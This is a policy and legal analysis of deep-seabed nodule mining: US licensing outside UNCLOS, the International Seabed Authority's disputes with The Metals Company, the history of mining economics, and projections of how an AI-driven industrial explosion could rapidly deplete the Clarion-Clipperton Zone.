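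Governments' later actions favour the opponents. All seven countries that agreed with the United States in 1984 to respect one another's mining sites have since joined UNCLOS. Their decisions carry special weight because they were among the few countries able to mine, and international courts look closely at the practice of the states a rule affects most. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, argued after the executive order that the ban on exploiting the Area outside UNCLOS binds every country, including those that have not ratified the convention.

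American conduct after 1994 also weakens the persistent-objector argument. The United States co-sponsored the resolution that adopted the 1994 Agreement, signed the Agreement and was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998. Later administrations told the Senate that American companies needed the treaty to get secure mining rights. Lockheed Martin kept its two American licences but did not mine under them. When interest in nodules revived, the company used a British subsidiary, UK Seabed Resources, to get contracts from the Authority.

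None of this is conclusive. A government can believe that mining outside a treaty is lawful and still want the treaty's secure rights, because mining without them is commercially risky. By signing the 1994 Agreement, the United States took on at most a duty not to defeat its purpose before deciding whether to join. It can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to ratify, though it has never formally withdrawn its signature.

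Article 137 bans countries from owning the seabed and from taking its minerals without the Authority's permission. The first ban almost certainly binds the United States, which disclaims any such ownership in its own act. The second is less clearly binding as customary law, because it requires a country to submit to the decisions of an organisation it never joined, and governments rarely accept such a duty without a treaty. But near-universal membership, the 1970 vote and the absence of any rival mining since make a serious case that the United States may no longer take the minerals as it pleases. The American position is legally arguable, but few other governments now share it.

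Even if the United States won this point completely, the company would get less than it needs, because freedom of the high seas would also let every other country outside the treaty mine the same site.

A binding judgment is unlikely because the United States has not accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber hears cases within the UNCLOS system. The Authority's Council or Assembly could ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion. This would not bind the United States, but it would show 171 states, and the banks and shipping firms based in them, how the court responsible for the Area interprets the law.

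### Pollution duties without the treaty

Mathlouthi (2026) asks what a country outside UNCLOS owes if its miners pollute the Area, leaving aside who may take the nodules. Part XI of the treaty is a bargain about who may mine and who benefits, while Part XII protects the marine environment. Mathlouthi argues that the basic duties in Part XII apply to every country as customary law, whether or not it accepted Part XI.

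The duties are to prevent pollution, supervise companies with due diligence and assess environmental effects before work begins. The evidence for them comes partly from the United States' own practice and partly from the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States ratified. Article 24 requires countries to make regulations against pollution from exploiting the seabed.

Article 209 of UNCLOS goes further by requiring a country's pollution rules for its ships in the Area to be at least as effective as the international ones. Mathlouthi accepts that this article does not itself bind the United States, but treats it as evidence of how much care customary law demands. The international standard is incomplete because the Authority has no rules for commercial mining. Mathlouthi coins the term "referential arbitrage" for leaving an institution while remaining subject to a duty that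 refers to its rules. The paper concludes that the standard requires less than its supporters assume, but still requires something.

The argument is strongest on sediment plumes. Currents can carry sediment from the mining machine and the ship's waste water beyond the licensed area. Suppose an American-licensed ship mines beside a site that Germany is exploring, and its plume settles on that site. Germany could complain that the United States authorised harm beyond the licensed area without taking proper care. It would not have to prove that the Authority owns the nodules, or that the United States needed the Authority's permission to mine.

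The 1972 London Convention, which controls the dumping of waste at sea, excludes discharges from seabed mining. According to Mathlouthi, the drafters assumed that a seabed regime would cover them. A country that licenses mining outside that regime benefits from the exclusion without accepting the rules that were supposed to govern those discharges.

Mathlouthi's paper begins with the premature claim that the United States has started to license commercial recovery, but its legal argument does not depend on that claim. The argument's practical effect is probably modest at first. The 1980 US Act already requires an environmental impact statement, so the United States can say that it meets the duty to assess. The dispute would then be over whether the assessment was good enough, and the Fisheries Service's complaints about missing data would be useful evidence that it was not. Arguing that the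 assessment was inadequate is narrower and easier to defend than arguing that the whole project is illegal.

### One company in both systems

The Metals Company still owns Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, which have kept their exploration contracts with the Authority. It applied for US permits through TMC USA, a separate company in the same group. TMC USA's first application for a recovery permit covered about 25,000 square kilometres inside Nauru Ocean Resources' contract area, including the site of the 2022 mining trial.

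An American permit keeps other American companies off a site, and a contract from the Authority keeps off companies from every country in UNCLOS. Holding both would protect the group's site from nearly every company able to mine it, so the contracts remain valuable even if the group never applies to the Authority for permission to mine.

The group also benefits from work done under the Authority's system. TMC USA's application draws on more than a decade of environmental studies and engineering. Much of this was done while Nauru Ocean Resources had the exclusive right to explore the site, which came from the reserved areas.

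The Council responded in July 2025 by asking the Legal and Technical Commission to investigate possible breaches by contractors. It told the Commission to respect due process and give contractors and their sponsors a real opportunity to reply. The difficult legal question is whether a contractor breaks its contract when a sister company seeks the same minerals under another country's law. Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining have promised to comply with Part XI, but TMC USA has made no such promise to the Authority.

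If the Authority treats each company separately, the contractors may have done nothing wrong unless they directly helped the American project, for example by transferring data they were not free to share. If it treats the whole group as one economic unit, it can judge the contractors by their parent's plans. Lawyers have been debating whether this "economic unity" theory would allow the Authority to deny contract extensions. The theory matches how the business works, since one parent controls all three companies. But in 2011 the Authority accepted the Nauruan subsidiary as Nauruan because Nauru had registered and sponsored it, so the Authority would now have to explain why ownership matters more than it did then.

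The available penalties are limited too. Under UNCLOS, the Authority can suspend or terminate a contract if the contractor commits serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, or ignores a binding ruling. It can fine contractors for lesser breaches. Except in an environmental emergency, it must give the contractor a reasonable chance to go to court before carrying out any of these penalties.

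Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber while the inquiry was still under way. The chamber had never before heard a dispute between opposing parties. Nauru Ocean Resources claimed that the Authority's compliance inquiries violated its rights to due process and fair treatment.

On 18 July 2026 the Chamber issued provisional measures in both cases, which are temporary orders that apply until a court decides the dispute. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes them as the first judicial guidance on how the Authority should use its discretion in the meantime, and as linking effective regulation with procedural fairness. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that Nauru's government called the result a unanimous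 decision in favour of its company. Nauru supported the company in the case, so its account is not neutral.

The Chamber has not yet ruled on whether the Authority violated the companies' rights, and it has not cleared the companies of breaching their contracts. A final judgment about procedure might not settle whether a corporate group may pursue the same nodules in both systems.

Two days after the orders, the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract by five years, as the Commission had recommended. The contract was due to expire that week. The company's group was trying to mine outside the system, but the 1994 Agreement gave the Council little room to refuse. It requires an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to follow its plan and could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control. The company had an obvious reason of this kind, because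 the Council had still not adopted the mining rules. Refusing on the basis of an unfinished inquiry would also have been risky so soon after the Chamber's orders.

The Authority gave up some leverage by extending the contract but kept a legal relationship with the group. If it had let the contract lapse, it could have offered the site to someone else. TMC USA could then have kept seeking a license in Washington with no sister company bound by that contract, and the new contractor might have found an American-licensed ship on its site.

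### How other governments have reacted

The day after the executive order, China's foreign ministry said the American plan violated international law and harmed the interests of the international community. China has good reason to defend the system, since its organisations hold five of the 31 contracts and the United States has no vote. But its objection is not only self-interested, because it also joined the Group of 77 in rejecting national mining laws in the 1980s.

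Japan has been more cautious. It supports the Authority, holds exploration rights through it and wants the regulations finished, but it also wants minerals that do not come from China. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan and the United States would look into developing rare-earth mud near Minamitorishima. That mud lies in Japan's exclusive economic zone, so cooperation there is compatible with UNCLOS and does not imply support for American licences in the Area.

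Processing is the harder case for Japan. The Metals Company has worked with Pacific Metals, a Japanese smelting firm, on turning nodules into usable metal. The 1980 US Act normally requires processing in the United States, but the Environmental Law Institute's *DSHMRA Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that an applicant can submit a justification for doing it abroad. If a ship brought nodules mined under a US licence to Japan, the government would have to decide whether letting the smelter buy them meant recognising rights that Article 137 forbids it to recognise.

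European allies have mostly sided with the Authority. The European Commission expressed regret over the executive order, and French President Emmanuel Macron said at the UN ocean conference in June 2025 that it was madness to rush to exploit the deep seabed. Britain and other countries oppose commercial mining for now. Canada, where The Metals Company has its headquarters, has helped draft the proposed standard on who really controls a contractor. These allies have criticised the American approach but have not announced penalties for companies that take part in it.

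It may matter more that no ally has revived its own mining law or agreed to respect the new American licences. The Maritime Executive reports that no other country is known to accept applications for mining in international waters on its own authority. In the 1980s a handful of rich countries could offer one another's companies some protection, but the United States is now acting alone, although its allies have not yet had to choose between their treaty duties and accepting a shipment of metal mined under an American licence.

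### Ways to constrain an outsider

The simplest response is to refuse to recognise title, which UNCLOS parties already have a duty to do. Its effect depends on where the metal goes. A court in a party state could decline to treat the company as the lawful owner of a cargo of nodules. A bank there might then refuse to lend against the cargo, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. But the company would have clear title under American law, and if an American ship took the nodules to an American refinery for an American buyer, no foreign court would need to be involved.

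*Combating unregulated mining* (Wang, 2026) proposes a more active system based on the rules against illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing. Under those rules, port states can deny entry or services to ships from countries that have not joined the relevant fishing agreements, importing countries can refuse their catch, and governments can withhold subsidies. Wang argues that similar measures could constrain "IUU mining" in practice, even if UNCLOS does not legally bind the country that licensed it.

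The Authority could keep a public list of ships and companies that mine nodules without its permission. Member states would close their ports to the listed ships, except in emergencies. Importers would need a certificate showing where seabed metal came from, much as fish sellers in some markets need documents for their catch. Governments would also stop export-credit agencies and public banks from financing listed projects.

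Each part has a weak point. Port closures would have limited effect if the ships used American ports, although the Clarion-Clipperton Zone is far from most harbours and crews may need repairs or supplies elsewhere. Certificates would work best for raw nodules, which are easy to recognise. Once a refinery mixes the nickel with metal from land, a buyer cannot tell where it came from without reliable records. A ban on subsidies would stop other governments from supporting the project, but the United States could still buy the metal for its stockpile or pay for a refinery.

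The fishing comparison also leaves out a difference in power. Measures against illegal fishing often target ships registered in small countries that need access to large markets. The United States is a very large market and can retaliate with tariffs. It could also challenge an import ban under world trade rules. The governments imposing the ban would have to show that an environmental or conservation exception applied and that they treated similar mining by other countries the same way. Small states that depend on American trade or aid would find it hard to join such a ban.

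Pressure on companies in party states looks more promising. Article 139 makes each UNCLOS party responsible for ensuring that its nationals, and companies they effectively control, follow Part XI in the Area. That duty could reach well beyond sponsoring states. Canada could restrict the parent company, and Switzerland could restrict Allseas, the Swiss-based contractor that helped build and operate the 2022 mining system. Each country would be applying its own law to its own companies, unlike with a ban on American metal.

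The group could respond by moving its headquarters to the United States and switching from foreign to American suppliers. That would take time and money, and some offshore expertise would be hard to replace quickly. Governments would therefore have the most influence before commercial mining starts, while the company still needs foreign ships, investors and processing plants.

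## Did the treaty prevent a grab, or was mining never worthwhile?

Nobody has mined the Area commercially in the 44 years since governments adopted UNCLOS. The treaty may have prevented mining by banning appropriation and requiring the Authority's permission, or companies may have had economic reasons not to open a mine even if the law had allowed it. The absence of mines is equally consistent with both explanations, so better evidence has to come from when companies spent money, when they stopped, and where they sought legal rights.

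If the law held back companies that could have made large profits, it is an encouraging precedent for other unowned resources. But mining may simply have been a bad investment, in which case there was little for the law to prevent.

### Forty years of forecasts

The idea that nodules were worth a fortune came largely from John Mero, an American engineer. The historian Shaine Scarminach, in Edge Effects' *Diving into the History of Seabed Mining*, traces the commercial interest to Mero's 1960 magazine article and a later book. Pardo took many of his figures from the book. According to the record of his speech in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he told delegates that the Pacific's nodules held 14.7 billion tons of nickel, enough for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption. He said that mining and processing would cost $28.50 a ton, that the metal in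 each ton would sell for $40 to $100, and that commercial exploitation was "imminent".

Mero had counted metal on the seabed whether or not it could be mined at a profit. Ranganathan points out that the study Pardo relied on included a warning that only a fraction would be profitable to mine. Pardo left the warning out and called the estimate conservative. The current estimate for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the richest field, is 274 million tonnes of nickel, less than 2% of Mero's figure for the whole Pacific.

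Mero's own numbers were also a reason to expect lower profits. He calculated that an operation large enough to supply all the nickel the United States used would also produce twice as much cobalt and three times as much manganese as the country consumed. Selling that much metal would push prices down. Pardo treated this as a danger to countries that exported the same metals, but it would hurt the miners too. Gorham (1978), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cites a model in which mining 7 million tonnes of nodules a year lowered the price of nickel by about 12% and of cobalt by about 10%.

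Forecasters kept expecting mining within about ten years. In 1974 the United Nations published a table forecasting the metal that nodules would supply in 1985. Two years later, Kissinger told Kenyan officials that companies could already work more than 100 valuable sites. Gorham thought mining might begin in the early 1980s, but the forecasts of pre-tax return he collected ranged from 9% to 112%, too wide a range to guide an investor.

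Industrial governments were less hopeful in private. Ranganathan cites British records of 1973 talks among five powers, where officials expected high costs to leave "insignificant" funds for other countries to share and were reluctant to tell developing countries this.

Some consultants still value the seabed much as Mero did. Arthur D. Little's *Seabed mining* advertises a $20 trillion opportunity. The six mines in Bombaka and Tippet's scenario would together earn about $16 billion a year, so they would take roughly 1,250 years to earn $20 trillion.

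### What the consortia spent

In 1970 Deepsea Ventures, a subsidiary of the American company Tenneco, tested a system for lifting nodules from a depth of about 800 metres (Carboex, *Dreams of Optimizing the Ocean*, 2024). International consortia followed, whose members included Kennecott Copper, Lockheed, International Nickel and Sumitomo (U.S. Naval Institute). Some brought up and processed tons of nodules, but none opened a mine.

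One famous seabed mining venture was a cover story the CIA used in 1974 for raising a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific. Ranganathan lists reports of the venture among those that kept developing countries hopeful about the industry.

*Seabed Materials* (Broadus 1987) gives the best account of the actual spending. James Broadus, an economist at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, used scattered public records and industry sources to estimate that companies and governments had spent more than $650 million since the early 1960s, in 1982 dollars. Annual spending peaked at nearly $100 million in 1978–79 and then fell sharply. The number of seabed mining patents followed a similar path, which makes the estimate more believable.

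These sums were small for the companies involved. Of the 12 that Broadus examined, only one spent more than 7% of its exploration and research budget on seabed mining between 1976 and 1980. Engineers at the time expected one mine to cost $1.3 to $1.8 billion to build and $224 to $440 million a year to run. So in over twenty years, the whole industry had spent at most about half the cost of building one mine. The consortia had paid for a chance to mine later, and most could afford to lose the money.

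Metal prices help explain both the enthusiasm and the retreat. Gorham calculated that the metal in a typical nodule more than doubled in price in the decade to 1975, but after inflation it was worth only about as much as in 1957. By the mid-1980s Broadus found that real prices had been falling throughout the decade and were well below their long-run trend. The recession of the early 1980s had cut demand, and there was plenty of metal on land, where known nickel resources would have lasted 174 years at the rate of use at the time.

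Later writers give different causes for the failure. In *Treasures from the abyss*, Glasby attributes it to the price collapse, the "onerous provisions" of UNCLOS and excessive optimism, without saying which mattered most. Jeffrey McGee and colleagues, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind*, name only economic and technical causes.

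### What a mine might earn now

On paper, a nodule mine now looks profitable. In Bombaka and Tippet's scenario, each mine has revenue of about $2.7 billion a year. In August 2025 The Metals Company published a pre-feasibility study for part of its Nauru-sponsored site, which put the project's net present value at $5.5 billion and its rate of return at 27%. The Authority's 2019 briefing note treats 17 to 18% as the lowest return a company would accept.

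There are good reasons to discount these figures. The 27% comes from a company that needs to raise money, and the MIT model was already projecting an 18% return in 1978. Broadus cites research on other pioneering projects that found early cost estimates for unproven technology are usually too low and often too uncertain to use. Nobody has yet run a nodule mine for a year, so there are no real operating costs to compare with the estimates.

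### The case that the law held companies back

Before the negotiations began, people were already warning that legal uncertainty would deter investors. Pardo opened his 1967 speech by quoting a US congressman who feared that new legal barriers would "impair and deter investment". Gorham wrote in 1978 that full-scale private investment would probably have to wait until a treaty or an American law settled who owned what.

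A simple calculation shows how this works. Let I be the cost of building a mine, V the present value of its later profits, and p the chance that the company keeps its site. If losing the site means losing everything, the mine is worth building only when

pV > I

Suppose the mine costs $1.5 billion. If the company has a 90% chance of keeping the site, the later profits must be worth at least $1.67 billion to justify building it. If the chance is 50%, they must be worth at least $3 billion. Doubtful title can therefore stop a mine that would otherwise make a reasonable profit. It is much less of an obstacle to a very profitable mine. If the later profits were worth $30 billion, the company would go ahead with any chance above 5% of keeping the site.

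Companies did behave as if title mattered. Lockheed Martin has never mined under its two American licences, which *A Global Politics Perspective on Deep-Sea Mining* lists as active until June 2027. When interest in nodules revived, it turned to the Authority. The two companies that The Metals Company now owns also applied to the Authority, through Nauru and Tonga, although an American subsidiary could have applied under the 1980 US Act.

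The unused licences are weak evidence by themselves. Broadus argues that companies may collect patents and mine sites partly to keep rivals out, with no plan to produce soon. The companies' choice of the Authority over the United States is better evidence, because they accepted more obligations in return for rights that far more governments would respect. But it was also a good deal, since the Nauruan and Tongan companies got reserved areas that other contractors had already surveyed.

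### What the timing shows

Spending peaked in 1978–79, when nobody knew what the treaty would say or whether Congress would pass a mining law. In 1980 the United States gave its companies a legal route, and by 1984 seven allied governments had agreed to respect American sites and one another's. If insecure legal rights to sites had been the main obstacle, spending should have recovered. Instead, Broadus found the consortia largely dormant, apart from legal manoeuvres to secure their claims. The 1980 US Act did not allow commercial mining before 1988, but a company that planned to start then would have been building its equipment. The hostile treaty text of 1982 may have discouraged some investors, but it cannot explain a decline that began earlier.

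Another test is the 1994 Agreement, which removed most of the terms that companies disliked. No rush followed, and private interest returned only after metal prices had recovered. The prices of many raw materials rose by about 15% a year between 2000 and 2010, according to the UN's environment programme (UNEP, 2014). The companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga first applied in 2008.

Experience in national waters, where one government can grant undisputed rights, also supports the economic explanation. Papua New Guinea licensed Nautilus Minerals to mine sulphides and took a 15% stake in the project. The company still became insolvent in 2019, as McMillan recounts in *The deep sea and the race to mine the abyss*. The $6 million bid for exploration leases in American waters in November 2026 was about $47 per square kilometre. An exploration lease is only an early step, but this is a low price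 for secure access to supposedly vast wealth.

Norway is a different case, and it shows that secure title does not help if a government changes its mind. The country opened 280,000 square kilometres of its Arctic seabed to exploration in January 2024, then suspended licensing until at least 2029 after budget negotiations.

The rush since 2021 is harder to explain by metal prices alone. Nauru invoked the two-year rule in June 2021, when carmakers and governments expected batteries to need far more nickel and cobalt. The push to mine then grew stronger even though Indonesian mines expanded and nickel's average price fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024.

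Politics had changed more than the market. In April 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals during its trade dispute with the United States. Nodules are mainly a source of other metals, but the restrictions made any supply outside China more attractive to American officials. Later that month President Trump ordered faster permits and a study of buying seabed metal for the national stockpile. The Metals Company's shares had traded below $1 in late 2024. McMillan reports that they reached around $6 in the weeks after the order, and that the refiner Korea Zinc invested $85.2 million in June.

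The share price rose sixfold in a few months, though the nodules were worth no more to mine than before. Investors were apparently responding to a government that was willing to license the mining and perhaps to buy the metal. This is the best evidence that law and policy now limit the industry, though we can't tell from the share price how much of the gain came from the licence and how much from the hope of subsidies.

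Until about 2010, companies probably didn't mine the deep seabed mostly because the economics were poor. Since then, the unfinished rules and doubts about whether companies would legally own minerals mined outside the Authority's system have probably delayed at least one company that was ready to try. It is still unknown whether that company would have made money.

### What a US permit would reveal

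NOAA has not yet granted a commercial permit. If it does, the permit alone will not settle the question, because the company will still have to raise the money for a mine. Investors' response will be more informative.

| What happens after a permit | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Private lenders pay for a mine, and it makes money without subsidies | The law had been holding back a viable industry |
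| Lenders refuse unless a government covers the risk of losing the site | Disputed title still deters investment |
| Lenders refuse even with that risk covered | Costs, metal prices or technology are the main problem |
| A mine opens only because the US government guarantees a price | The government will pay for secure supply, whether or not mining is profitable |
| Contractors leave the Authority for American licences | The regime had depended on the lack of an attractive alternative |

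Environmental opposition complicates all of these. Pecoraro and Shah note that BMW, Volkswagen and Samsung SDI have backed a pause and consider seabed metal incompatible with their purchasing policies for now. They also note that a growing number of insurers exclude seabed mining. A licensed mine with sound title and low costs could still fail because few companies would insure it or buy from it.

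The Authority could provide a cleaner test by finishing its mining rules. Its contractors could then obtain title that nearly every country would recognize. If metal prices were high and still no contractor applied to mine, the legal explanation would look weak.

### Rules that were cheap to keep

For most of the regime's history, governments and companies have given up very little by staying within it. Pecoraro and Shah cite a study that found more than half of the treaty's members would receive less than $50,000 a year from mining in the medium term. The record suggests only that common rules can influence where companies seek rights when profits are small or doubtful. It gives little reason to expect the same restraint if AI-driven growth made an unowned resource extremely profitable.

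Offshore oil is the closest seabed example of a resource clearly worth taking, and coastal states took nearly all of it after Truman's 1945 claim. By 1987 offshore oil and gas earned about $80 billion a year, compared with a little over $600 million for all other seabed minerals combined.

The comparison is imperfect, because every country with a coast gained something from Truman's rule and so had a reason to accept it. A country that tried to take the best of the Area for itself would offer the others nothing. They would have more reason to resist, but they have never had to decide how much they would sacrifice to stop another country from taking the nodules.

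## How would AI-driven industry change a race for unowned resources?

AI could make industry grow so fast that a resource that would last thousands of years at today's rate of use runs out in about a decade. It could also let the first country to take such a resource turn a short lead into a lasting one. Both depend on an industrial explosion, which has not begun.

### How an industrial explosion would work

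Human labour currently limits how fast industry can grow. A country that builds a second car factory has to find people to work in it, so it has little reason to spend most of its output on new factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describe how AI could remove that limit:

1. **AI supplies skilled labour.** Once AI can do the work of engineers and managers, companies can get more of that work by making more chips. At first, AI would design the robots and direct the people who build them.
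2. **Robots supply physical labour.** AI takes over the controls from human operators, and machines do the digging, welding and assembly.
3. **Output builds more of both.** The robots mine materials, make parts and put up factories, power plants and chip plants, which produce more robots and more AI.
4. **Growth continues until something stops it.** The likely limits are energy, materials and regulation.

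Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robot hardware is not the main obstacle. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine with a competent operator can do skilled work. The costs also look manageable. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

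Energy and materials leave a lot of room for growth. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, but mining is only about 1% of output, so even much costlier ore would do little to slow growth.

Regulation is harder to predict. Binder thinks it could slow the build-out but not stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer and "someone would say yes". This argument is plausible, but it is weaker than the one about materials because governments sometimes turn down large profits.

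### Estimates of the growth rate

Binder's estimate is the most closely tied to data. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and data on each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder calculates that if machines did all the work and nearly all output went into building more capacity, the whole system could double in size roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

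A version with only one product shows what drives the result:

doubling time in years = 0.69 × k / s

k is the value of the machines and buildings needed to produce one unit of output a year, and s is the share of output, after repairs, that goes into expansion. If k is 1.2 and everything goes into expansion, output doubles in 10 months. If half does, output doubles in 20 months, which is also Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, so s is very small.

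Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a similar figure for the period just after AI matches human workers. The much shorter estimates depend on technology that does not exist yet.

| Source | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | About 1 year | American production methods of 2017; almost everything reinvested |
| Binder | 20 months | The same methods; half of output reinvested |
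| Binder | Nearly 2 years | The same methods at today's costs; no fossil fuels |
| Forethought | About 1 year at first, perhaps weeks later | AI matches human workers, then technology approaches its limits |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A few years to a few months, perhaps days or weeks at the peak | Current speed of building factories and robots; for the peak, how fast living things reproduce |

Yearly doubling is a reasonable figure to plan around. It is cautious in assuming no new inventions, but it also assumes that owners put nearly everything into expansion. The figure applies to an automated economy that is already running. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, because robots and the tools to make them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

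### Where physical automation stands

Robots are still a long way from running such an economy. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but the robots could do little useful work, so most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Industrial robot arms are far more useful, and manufacturers made about 570,000 a year, but their production was doubling only every eight years. In August 2026 Binder described the best AI-controlled robots as able to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

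Better AI would not immediately produce more machines. Denain and Rivière find that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in Western countries, although Western firms could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, are the parts in shortest supply. If every reducer of the scarcest types went into humanoid robots, the world could make about 500,000 of these robots a year.

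Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They judge that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. These figures are compatible with Binder's because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their figures cover the slow early years, before Binder's yearly doubling.

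### How long the nodules would last

The Clarion-Clipperton Zone shows what such growth could do to a resource that looks inexhaustible. *Deep-ocean polymetallic nodules and cobalt-rich ferromanganese crusts in the global ocean* (Hein and Mizell, 2022) gives a conservative estimate of 21.1 billion dry tonnes of nodules there. *Report to the International Seabed Authority* (Kirchain, Roth and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier mining models from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which one collector lifts about 3 million dry tonnes a year.

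At that constant rate, a single mine would take about 7,000 years to empty the field. Now suppose that total output doubles every year as more mines open. After n years, the miners have taken

3 × (2ⁿ − 1) million tonnes

which reaches 21.1 billion in just under 13 years.

| Year | Output that year (million tonnes) | Share of the field gone by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 48 | 0.4% |
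| 10 | 1,536 | 15% |
| 11 | 3,072 | 29% |
| 12 | 6,144 | 58% |
| 13 | 8,815 (all that is left) | 100% |

If output doubled every six months instead, the field would last just under seven years.

If mining doubles every year, the starting figures make little difference to how soon the field runs out. One stakeholder told the MIT team that a single collector could collect only about 2.3 million tonnes a year, and the team switched to a two-collector mine producing 3.86 million tonnes a year. Starting from the larger mine would empty the field only about four months sooner. Much of the zone is also too steep or too poor in nodules to mine. But even if miners could recover only a third of the total, yearly doubling would exhaust that third in about 11 years.

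The growth rate matters much more, and no current plan comes close to the rate in the example. The Metals Company's study of its Nauru-sponsored site projects that production will rise to 12 million wet tonnes a year within five years of starting, according to Mining Technology's *NORI-D polymetallic nodule project*. Output in the example's fifth year is four times that, even before subtracting the water from the company's figure. The twelfth year would need about 2,000 mines. Researchers expect one operation to cover 400 square kilometres a year, so the mines would scrape an area larger than Turkey in that year.

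The example is a calculation rather than a forecast, but it shows that the Authority's pace would be badly suited to an industrial explosion. The Authority began work on its exploitation rules in 2014 and still had none in December 2026. If the first mine had opened when that work began and output had doubled every year, more than half the nodules would have been gone by then. If output had doubled every six months, the field would already have been empty for about five years. Even the two-year rule would give miners time to quadruple their output at the slower rate and multiply it by sixteen at the faster one.

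The warning signs would also come late. If mining doubled every year, 99.6% of the nodules would still be on the seabed after five years, and a government could easily conclude that it had plenty of time to negotiate. After ten years 85% would remain, but miners would take the rest in less than three more years.

### How a temporary lead could become permanent

Nodules alone would probably not make one country dominant, since there is plenty of metal on land. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about energy and territory. A country with a temporary lead in AI could buy up the best sites for power plants, or build huge solar farms on the high seas or in space, before others understood what these places were worth. Once the equipment was there, it would be hard to remove even if its legal basis was doubtful. They compare this with Russia, whose better military technology helped it expand its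 territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia is still powerful largely because of the land it kept.

A solar farm on the high seas would fall outside Part XI of UNCLOS, which covers only minerals. It could also be very large. To produce a hundred times the energy people use now, a country would have to capture about 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Perfectly efficient panels could do that on less than 2% of the ocean's surface, and real ones would need several times that area.

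Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so there is far more energy beyond Earth. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give "two-billionths", which is about four times too high.) Forethought's essay suggests that a country able to use all of the Sun's energy could raise output by a factor of a billion if it had enough raw materials. That factor compares the Sun's whole output with all the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is already about 10,000 times the energy people use.

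The essay's argument that a technological lead could become permanent holds even if each country takes resources only in proportion to its economic output. Suppose a country produces 90% of the world's output because its technology is ahead, and it takes 90% of the solar system's resources. When other countries eventually learn the same technology, they would normally catch up, but here they would have only a tenth of the solar system's energy to run it on. The essay also describes a winner-takes-all race, in which a country with 60% of world output takes more than 90% of the resources, but it leaves open whether space would work that way.

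The country would first have to get so far ahead, and the essay argues that it might do so by outgrowing everyone else. If each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its own output, its output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Take a leader with an output of 2, a rival with 1, and a k of 0.1, so that they start out growing at 20% and 10% a year. After four and a half years, the leader's output is 20 and the rival's is 1.8. A lead of two to one has become eleven to one, whereas it would have stayed the same if both had grown at one constant rate. The formula reaches infinity after five years, so it can describe only part of any real expansion.

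It also treats each country as if it grew alone. When countries trade, the size of the whole trading group matters, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined. The United States has about a quarter. The essay notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

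Copying is a more serious problem for the argument. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by selling their services abroad. An American AI might show a German manufacturer how to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. The essay tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely case, according to the essay, is that a group of allies extends today's export controls on AI chips.

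One company could conceivably outgrow the rest of the world. If it owned $1 trillion of equipment that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. According to the essay, this is unlikely because the company would need a monopoly on the best AI, extremely fast robots and a government that did not intervene.

### Reasons to doubt the race

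Physical bottlenecks could delay all of this by years, because mining companies need ships and refineries as well as robots. The Metals Company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, told S&P Global that the company could convert a drillship and "be in production within a week", but he was promoting the project. A slow start would make the nodules run out later, giving governments more time to agree on rules, but the field would last only 13 years once yearly doubling began.

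A permanent bottleneck would matter much more. Binder considers an economy where people still have to do one task in twenty. It could grow twentyfold before running short of workers, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. If they had not, and nodule mining levelled off at twenty times the first mine's output, the field would last about 350 years. The case for urgency therefore depends on growth continuing well beyond twentyfold.

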